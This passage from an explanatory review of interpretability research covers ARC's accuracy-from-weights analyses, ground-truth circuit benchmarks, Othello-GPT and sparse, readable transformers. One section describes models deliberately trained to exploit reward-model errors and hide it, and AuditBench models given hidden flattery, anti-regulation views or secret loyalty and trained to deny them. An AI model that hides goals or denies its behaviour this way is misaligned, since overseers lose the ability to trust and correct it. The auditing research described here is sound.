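After the second number, the first position gets the score $u - v$ and the second position gets $v - u$.

Suppose the input is (3, 1). The first number, 3, gives the neurons the values 3 and −3, which the ReLU turns into (3, 0). In the next step, the sums are 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, which the ReLU turns into (0, 2). The scores are then 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2.

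| Input | Neurons after the first number | Neurons after the second | Scores | Position chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | second |
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | first |

If the inputs are $x_0$ and $x_1$, the sums before the last ReLU are always $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$, even when $x_0$ is negative, and the final scores are the same two numbers. This short argument proves that the smaller input always gets the higher score.

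Training produced less tidy weights, and the trained network is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC deduced this rate from the weights. It first rescaled the neurons so that the input weights were 1 and −1, which doesn't change any output. The second score minus the first is then

$$a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. Their values differ between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs, depending on which neurons are active. The network is right when this difference is positive for $x_0 > x_1$ and negative for $x_0 < x_1$.

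Four of the regions lie entirely on one side of the line $x_0 = x_1$, so for those it is enough to check which of the two coefficients is larger. The other two regions contain the line. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ were equal there, the network would never be wrong. In the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so it can confuse 1.0002 with 1 but not 1.001 with 1.

A mismatch of 1 in 2,048 tilts the network's dividing line away from the true one by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two regions. ARC draws the inputs from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes all directions in the plane equally likely, and a full circle is $2\pi$ radians. The share of inputs the network gets wrong is therefore about

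$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas a sampler would need tens of thousands of runs just to see a few errors.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights that link the neurons from one step to the next is larger or smaller than 1 in size, takes 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4, and the two near-matches add 11 each, since 2,048 is 2¹¹. This leaves almost nothing to explain. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly how much optimization it took to select this network, because it probably took optimization to make those coefficients match. It is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

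### From 32 parameters to 432

The ten-parameter analysis went through the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a long enough list of numbers, the checks would require more bits than the weights contain, so the result would no longer count as understanding. The checks would also take more computation than sampling.

ARC's next network finds the second largest of three numbers, with four hidden neurons, 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to replace several checks with one. Their two estimates of the network's accuracy use different amounts of computation and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they are about the smaller one. They also built a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

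The 432-parameter network, which takes ten numbers, is too deep for either approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable job, and decoded five. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others. With the weights rounded, and with $x$ as the number that has just come in, the five update as follows:

$$n_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4) \qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

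$$n_7 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x) \qquad n_6 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x)$$

$$n_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x)$$

The right-hand sides use the values from before the update. Given the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, the neurons would take these values:

| Number received | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
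| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 holds how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number before the latest, and neuron 1 ignores the number before that. In the last row, neuron 6 ignores the 5, so the largest remaining number is 3, and the latest number, 2, falls short of it by 1.

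These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with all ten leave-one-out maxima. It has 22 neurons and is 99% accurate.

Although the trained network has only 16 neurons, ARC could not match most of them to the neurons in its hand-built network. Most of the eleven undecoded neurons have many strong connections, unlike the five above. The rounding also introduces errors that ARC hasn't accounted for, and these matter more for neurons that depend on many others. So ARC has a good algorithm for the task and knows that the trained network does something similar in places, but it can't deduce from the weights why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 80%.

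ARC has issued an open challenge to design a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as random sampling does for the same amount of computation. To rule out a lucky guess, ARC suggests making many copies of the network, each with enough noise added to its weights to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the method's squared error over the copies. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, and thinks full understanding by surprise accounting would be harder still.

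### Attempts on the challenge

Two readers of ARC's post soon shared their progress on the network in the comments. One found that four neurons (1, 6, 7 and 8) closely follow a linear function of the largest number so far, the second largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. ARC had already decoded all of these except neuron 8. The reader called the finding far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

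The other, Martin Keane, went further and found that the network gets every answer right if all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, which suggests that interference from the other eight causes its mistakes. Removing almost any neuron hurt its accuracy badly. The network also seems to encode its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second largest.

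Someone replied to ask Keane whether he could turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights rather than just observing them. He then noticed that once the network has received a large number, the pattern of active and inactive neurons is quite stable. If the pattern is known, every ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so several steps combine into one matrix that can be analyzed with ordinary linear algebra. This looks promising because it replaces a huge number of regions with a few common patterns. But Keane wasn't sure he had followed the brief, and neither reader claimed to have met the challenge.

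ARC's later work has moved towards a related problem, estimating the average output of feed-forward networks with random, untrained weights. ARC has an algorithm that does this more efficiently than sampling by working out the statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on such algorithms. However, networks with random weights lack the learned structure that makes the AlgZoo networks hard.

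### Whether legibility requires this much

A reader can understand an internal state without being able to calculate the network's accuracy. For example, anyone who can subtract can learn in a minute what neuron 7 in the 432-parameter network represents, and can check the description on a new list of numbers. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition also does very well by the usual tests of an explanation, although they never deduced an accuracy from the weights.

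Other researchers have aimed for a weaker standard than ARC's and got further. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that automatically converts small recurrent networks into Python programs. ARC's second-largest networks are also recurrent. The method first turns the network into a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them, and then produces the program from that. It solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not. A programmer can read the resulting programs, so they are closer to what most people mean by legible than an accuracy estimate is.

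An explanation can also meet ARC's standard without being legible to a person. *Competing with sampling* expects that an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to humans, since only an algorithm has to read it. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability".

The strict standard has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds and can't be met by describing only the easy neurons. A summary of a talk on ARC's work, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could define mechanistic interpretability by its practical value. That value is mainly in estimating the chance of rare failures. ARC imagines a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who learns from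 the detector's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate the three chances with about three million samples in total, then multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

For most questions about a particular internal state, ARC asks for more than legibility requires. But the 432-parameter network would fall short of a looser standard too, because nobody has a checked plain-language description of what most of its neurons do. ARC's standard also rests on a conjecture that nobody has shown to hold for trained networks. The ARC researcher writes that, for identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate, there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag.

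## Test models whose inner workings are known in advance

There is no known correct explanation of the undecoded neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network, so nobody can check a proposed one against it. Researchers avoid this problem by using test models in which part of the answer is fixed in advance, then scoring a method on how much of it is recovered. In some test models they know the whole algorithm. In others they know only the vectors a layer uses, the situation the model is tracking, or a behavior someone trained into it.

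### A program turned into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that transforms the value at each position separately becomes a feed-forward block, and one that moves values between positions becomes an attention head.

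One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three steps:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

| Token | Mark | Selected positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
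| c | 0 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1 to 4 | 1/2 |

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, and Tracr reserves one for the mark and one for the average. The first feed-forward block writes the mark. An attention head in the second layer then attends equally to the selected positions, so at the token c it averages three marks and writes 1/3. The first attention block and the last feed-forward block do nothing, and exist only because every layer must have both.

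The compiler's list of what each number stands for is the ground truth. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "this token is an x" at every point in the model. The probe will succeed everywhere, even before the first layer, because the stream contains the token's identity from the start. But the attention head reads only the mark, which the feed-forward block writes later. If the researcher concluded from the probe's early success that the head could already do its job, anyone could use the compiler's list to show the mistake.

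Compiled models are much easier to read than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own place in the residual stream, so a reader could work out a good deal without any special method. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions. The x-counting model worked about as well with 6 numbers per token as with 14.

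A compressed sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. The original had a separate entry for every position a number could move to, whereas the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a method.

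### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) keep the program but get the weights by training. They built 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for Mary and John. They assign each step of a program to a component of the network, then train the network so that swapping activations has the same effect in the network as in the program.

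For example, the input "a x c c" has the marks 0, 1, 0, 0. If these replace the program's own marks while it processes "a x c x", it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The researchers make the same swap in the network by copying the activations of the component assigned to the marks from the run on "a x c c" into the run on "a x c x". Training penalizes the network if it returns anything else.

This leaves a loophole, because a component with no assigned step could do part of the work without any of these swaps exposing it. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of unassigned components and penalize any change in the output. The full objective is

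$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{answer}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{assigned}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unassigned}}$$

where the first term covers ordinary runs, the other two cover the two kinds of swap, and $\lambda$ is between 0.4 and 10 depending on the task. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data. Some unassigned components still mattered when the researchers set them to zero instead of swapping them. Either the intended circuits are not quite the whole truth, or zeroing is a poor test, as Rushing and Nanda also warned.

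A circuit-finding method gives every connection in the network a score. Gupta and colleagues measure how often a connection in the true circuit scores higher than one outside it. By this measure, Conmy and colleagues' method, ACDC, which removes one part at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison relied on circuits that people had found by hand and could not show which method was better.

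Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster but did poorly. It estimates each connection's importance from *gradients*, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A variant called EAP-IG, which combines gradients from several points between two inputs, did about as well as ACDC.

EAP may have failed because the test models had very small gradients, possibly a result of training them to perfect scores. Gupta and colleagues call the collection a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on it won't be faithful on the largest models either. But a method that fails here because of small gradients might still work on an ordinary model. Each network also performs only one task, so it has too few features for a useful test of sparse autoencoders.

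### Scores without an answer key

Most circuit research concerns ordinary language models, where the true circuit is unknown. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, present a benchmark that includes one network with a known circuit, trained in the InterpBench way to pick the right name, and four ordinary models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. For the ordinary models they measure how well a circuit stands in for the whole:

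$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$m$ is the gap between the scores of two possible answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component's activations replaced. If the gap is 4 for the whole model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 for the circuit, then $f$ = 4.5/6 = 0.75. The benchmark calculates $f$ for circuits of ten sizes and reports the average distance of $f$ from 1, where 0 is best.

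| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Both columns are for the task of picking the right name. Across all the tasks, the inputs version of EAP-IG did best on average. Patching each connection in turn came closest to GPT-2 small's behaviour, but it did worse than random scores on the network with a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this method on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections separately misses their joint effects. The columns cover different networks, and one network with a known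 circuit is weak evidence for ranking methods. But the GPT-2 small results alone would not have revealed a problem.

MIB also tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a model's activations, such as the carry in addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a researcher has found where a model stores the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

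The best method, distributed alignment search, learns directions by training on swaps like this one. Sparse-autoencoder latents did no better than the individual numbers in the activation vector. In one test, the variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, Llama gave the expected answer after 77% of swaps with the learned directions, 66% with selected individual numbers and 58% with latents.

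No method did well on the carry. The researchers had guessed that the models carry the 1, but the models may add some other way, so a low score could mean a bad method or a wrong guess. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods later did substantially better on this part of MIB. But a more flexible method can also fit a wrong guess more easily.

### When the better circuit gets the lower score

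MIB's distance is a measure of faithfulness, and researchers use such measures to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether these measures lead to good choices. They ran four circuit-finding methods, including ACDC and EAP, 30 times on each of 14 tasks, or 1,680 runs in total. Ten tasks came from InterpBench, and the other four came from ordinary language models with circuits that people had worked out by hand.

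They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same method had found for the same task. For each pair, they checked which circuit scored better on faithfulness over 100 prompts, and which one gave the whole model's answer more often on 100 new prompts. In their main comparison, they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts for both measurements.

On the ordinary models, the circuit that did worse on new prompts got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. On InterpBench, the range was 2.5% to 16.2%. Most of these reversals were small. On the ordinary models, the wrongly chosen circuit matched the model's answers only one or two percentage points less often, on average. With 100 prompts in each set, chance probably explains some of the reversals between such similar circuits.

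The mistakes got much worse when activations outside the circuit were replaced with zeros. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some of the known circuits' connections for others. On one InterpBench task, 72% of the altered circuits scored higher than the true one when the researchers used zeros, even though those circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When the researchers used activations from other prompts instead, the true circuit lost only about 1% of the time.

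Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to what they call *context distortion*. The parts inside a circuit take inputs from the parts outside it, so replacing the outside parts also changes what the circuit computes. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacements, even if it explains the intact model badly. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the model's own activations outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 sets of activations per pair, and in 96 pairs they found a set that corrected the ranking on both the original and new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

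In the study, the better circuit is the one that more closely reproduces the model's answers, which is easier to measure than whether it contains the true mechanism. On the task of completing Python documentation, the circuit worked out by hand gave the model's answer only 34% of the time, and three of the four methods did slightly better on average. A circuit could also match all the model's answers but compute them differently, as the Clock and Pizza networks do.

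### A storytelling model with known parts

Each InterpBench network does one artificial task. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) wanted a testbed that processes ordinary English, so in *Sparse Transformer* they trained one on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that Eldan and Li produced with GPT-4 in 2023. The stories are simple enough for a very small model to learn but still have characters, events and morals.

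The model has five layers, a residual stream of 256 numbers and 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block. For every token, each block keeps the eight most active neurons and sets the others to zero. The block's output is therefore a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, one per neuron, each scaled by its neuron's activity. Anyone can read this list off the weights, and it serves as the ground truth.

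The design doesn't guarantee that people can interpret each neuron, so Korznikov and colleagues tested this separately. They had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to sort 20 new texts into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. The sorting was correct 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

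They then tried to recover the list of vectors from one layer with a transcoder and with an SAE trained on the block's output. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same as the block itself. The score is the average, over all the true vectors, of the similarity to the closest learned one:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

Here $u_i$ is a true vector, $r_j$ is a learned one, $N$ is 8,192, and a cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, while 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24.

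The SAE's result is more troubling because the layer's output is exactly the kind of data SAEs are designed for, a sparse sum of fixed vectors, and the SAE had enough latents to hold them all. It reconstructed the output well, with a normalized error of 0.038, but its directions matched the true ones poorly. Their score of 0.465 is closer to the random level of 0.24 than to a perfect 1. Someone who saw only the reconstruction error would have had little reason to doubt the directions.

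The transcoder had an advantage because it had the same form as the block it was copying. Korznikov and colleagues therefore varied the number of active latents and the rule for selecting them, and the transcoder still did better every time. But all these variants resemble the block, so the size of the transcoder's lead may not carry over to models built differently.

Knowing the vectors doesn't show which neurons cause a particular prediction, so the researchers had to search for circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons on, and 20% with just those 11 off. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95%. These circuits include only feed-forward neurons, so they don't explain how the attention heads select tokens.

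The testbed can also show how neurons become polysemantic. The researchers trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each original neuron ended up spread mainly over about 20 new ones, and each new neuron mixed about 150 originals. One new neuron combined neurons for words like "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which have nothing obvious in common. This fits the account of superposition from the toy networks, here with features learned from English. But unlike an ordinary language model, the new block was trained to copy a sparse one.

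Korznikov and colleagues say that the model is too small to have features for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. The sparsity that makes its inner workings known also makes it unlike ordinary models, although some researchers hope to build larger models this way.

### Othello-GPT

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Because the moves determine the position, researchers can compute the true board at every step and check whether the model's activations contain it.

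Linear probes did poorly at reading whether a square was black, white or empty, while small nonlinear networks did well. Li and colleagues then changed the activations so that the nonlinear probe would read a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, so the model uses the board information in its activations to predict moves.

Neel Nanda and others later found that the linear probes had failed because they used the labels "black" and "white", while the model represents which discs belong to the player about to move. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so a linear probe for "black" can't use the number over a whole game. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", linear probes worked well, and the researchers could change the model's representation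 of the board by adding a simple vector to its activations.

Researchers knew the true state of the board but not how Othello-GPT encoded it. A method can therefore fail a test with a known answer because researchers described that answer using different features from the model's. Methods that need no labels avoid this problem but have had others. In 2024, Robert Huben reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT.

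The setting is artificial because ordinary text has no equivalent of the board. A computer can't calculate a complete description of the situation from the words. Researchers who know the board also still don't know how the model works out which moves are legal.

### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can plant a hidden objective in a large model and see whether others find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this, then gave it to four teams who did not know the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The audits with natural language autoencoders used the same kind of planted objective, but the auditors were AI agents.

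A single planted objective can't show which inspection methods work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models, made by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained each model on either 40,000 documents describing its behaviour or chats demonstrating it. They then trained it not to confess, using either examples of good denials alone or a method that also penalizes confessions. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

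The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition, it could chat with the model it was auditing and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
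|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, on prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, on prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Model's reply starts with words the helper model chose | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

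The three best tools need no access to activations. Five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents and from examples of denials, but made almost no difference on models that learned from chats. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

These figures measure what one agent did with each tool, so the activations may still have contained the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested alone but didn't raise the agent's success rate. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't tell the clues from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but drew no conclusion. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model, and a stronger auditor might do more with the same clues.

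The answer key also identifies only the behaviour, not the activations that produce it, so an auditor could succeed by asking clever questions without learning anything about the model's internals. The planted behaviour came from a short period of extra training, which can leave traces that ordinary training wouldn't.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents and examples of denials. It offered only modest gains on models trained on chats, and those gains largely disappeared when the training also penalized confessions. Nobody knows which of these models would resemble a system that developed a hidden behaviour without researchers planting it.

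## Models trained to be readable, and what happens as they grow

Most developers train a model to predict text as well as possible, and anyone who wants to understand it has to interpret the finished model. Some researchers instead change the training so that the model is easier to read. A team at OpenAI has trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. Mark Oskin of the University of Washington has replaced ordinary neurons with units that behave like switches. Guide Labs has added a layer of labeled concepts just before the output. OpenAI's method requires by far the most extra computation because it constrains every weight, while Guide Labs' method requires little because it leaves nearly all of the network unchanged.

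### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has a weight for every entry in the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over hundreds of entries and mix it with others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, allow only a few weights to differ from zero, about 1 in 1,000 in their sparsest models. A neuron then has only a handful of connections, and using more neurons than a concept needs becomes wasteful. (Korznikov and colleagues' storytelling testbed limits how many neurons are active at once, but leaves the weights dense.)

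They trained their models on Python code. After every training update, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The number of weights it keeps shrinks gradually over the first half of training.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or *circuit*, that does it nearly perfectly while every other part stays fixed at its average activation. They counted the nonzero weights, or *edges*, connecting the parts of each circuit. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

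One circuit, small enough to describe in full, closes Python strings with the right quotation mark. Python allows single or double marks around a string, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one entry of the stream. It relies mainly on two neurons in the first feed-forward block. In round numbers, one outputs 1 for an opening quotation mark of either kind and 0 for any other token, and the other outputs 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is always the same, so it always attends to the opening mark and copies the 1 or −1 to the end. A positive value there raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative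 value raises the score of the single one.

When Gao and colleagues removed these parts from the intact model, it could no longer do the task well. But replacing everything outside a circuit with its average is a fairly gentle test, and they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, which uses activations from other real inputs instead of averages.

Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one in 20 tokens, so a long nested list should look like a shorter flat one. When the researchers tested long nested lists, the full model made the error they had predicted from the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability made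 the same mistake.

These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team thinks the circuit would have been hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

### What sparsity costs

With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, since training then had more places to put each weight. So within one design, a bigger model can be easier to read. But Gao and colleagues say that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is an unsolved challenge, and Llama 3.1 405B has thousands of times that many.

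Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. A training run that takes a month for an ordinary model would take 8 to 83 years for a sparse one on the same hardware. This is partly because GPUs are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. The matrix units of an Nvidia H100 perform about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip, but calculations with scattered nonzero weights usually can't run on the matrix units. Gao and colleagues think better software could help, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones or to reach the frontier.

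They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished four-layer model, together with *bridges* that translate activations at each layer from one model to the other. Training rewards the pair for predicting well when one model does the first part of the computation and the other does the rest. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for "double quotation mark" to "single" and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit on another task worked less well. Two hand-picked edits in a tiny model don't show how much of the ordinary model the sparse one explains. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on important kinds of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, which would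 take less computing power than covering everything.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can each be explained, which is not true of ordinary models. It tested Gao and colleagues' coding model, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and, for comparison, an ordinary Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

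### Units that act like switches

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, leaves the weights dense and changes the neurons. In his feed-forward blocks, the hidden units $h$ are

$$A = \sigma(W_a x) \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x) \qquad h = [\,A \odot B\,;\; A \odot (1 - B)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector, $\sigma$ is the function that probes use to map a number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Oskin calls the entries of $A$ and $B$ *operands*. Half of the units respond when $A$ and $B$ are both present, and the other half when $A$ is present without $B$. If $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.1, the "both" unit gives 0.09 and the "$A$ without $B$" unit gives 0.81. The values that attention heads move have the same form. The design restricts what a unit can respond to, but not what it adds to the residual stream.

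An operand at 0.5 is neither clearly on nor clearly off. Oskin therefore added a penalty proportional to $v(1-v)$ for each operand value $v$, which is zero when $v$ is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. When he applied it to all the operands in the model, only 2% of the feed-forward operands still switched decisively in response to their input. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 153 to 240 on a test of long-range context.

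A short identity explains what happened. If an operand has mean $\mu$ and variance var, its average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}$$

A working detector that is 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A dead unit, stuck at 0, has no variance, and its penalty is also zero. Training reaches a dead unit more easily than a working detector. A dead unit is also hard to revive, because $\sigma$ is nearly flat at its extremes and the gradient there is close to zero.

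Oskin fixed this with a second penalty on any operand whose variance drops below 0.003. A detector that switches on for only 1% of tokens has a variance of about 0.0099, so the penalty does not affect it. This change raised the share of legible feed-forward operands to 25% and lowered perplexity to 144. He then let each unit learn its own mixture of the switch-like operation and an ordinary neuron, and penalized the ordinary part. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a conventional one, and 78% of its feed-forward operands and 50% of its attention value channels were legible by his measure.

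Oskin counts an operand as legible if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. This doesn't require anyone to be able to say what the operand responds to, so one that switched on for several unrelated inputs would pass. He checked separately whether a unit's output pointed to a recognizable category of words, and 38.7% of feed-forward units passed, or 65.3% when he also allowed a lens fitted to each layer. The 78% share of legible operands is also unstable. Many operands have a variance just above the threshold, so the share can change by tens of points from one checkpoint to another. Most units also kept some of the ordinary neuron, and the average mixture was 81% switch.

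### Redundant copies

Readable units did not correspond one-to-one with concepts. When Oskin switched off "both" units one at a time, the loss barely changed, but switching off all of them raised it by 0.65. In the first layer, these units computed only a handful of different things, with about 180 copies of each. In later layers, the more abstract concepts were spread over many units, and no single unit reproduced them.

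This makes a concept hard to edit. To change one, Oskin had to alter a group of units that fire together, typically 562. Each concept direction was also an input to 21 later units on average, and to as many as 1,200. Stronger edits caused larger changes to the model's predictions in places unrelated to the concept.

Copies of a unit have strongly correlated activity. Oskin trained further models with a penalty on the squared correlation between every pair of operands, which discourages copies.

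| Strength of the penalty | Average correlation | Inputs needed to describe a unit | Readers per concept | Legible feed-forward operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 20.8 | 78.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 63.4% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 14.9 | 1.4 | 62.2% |

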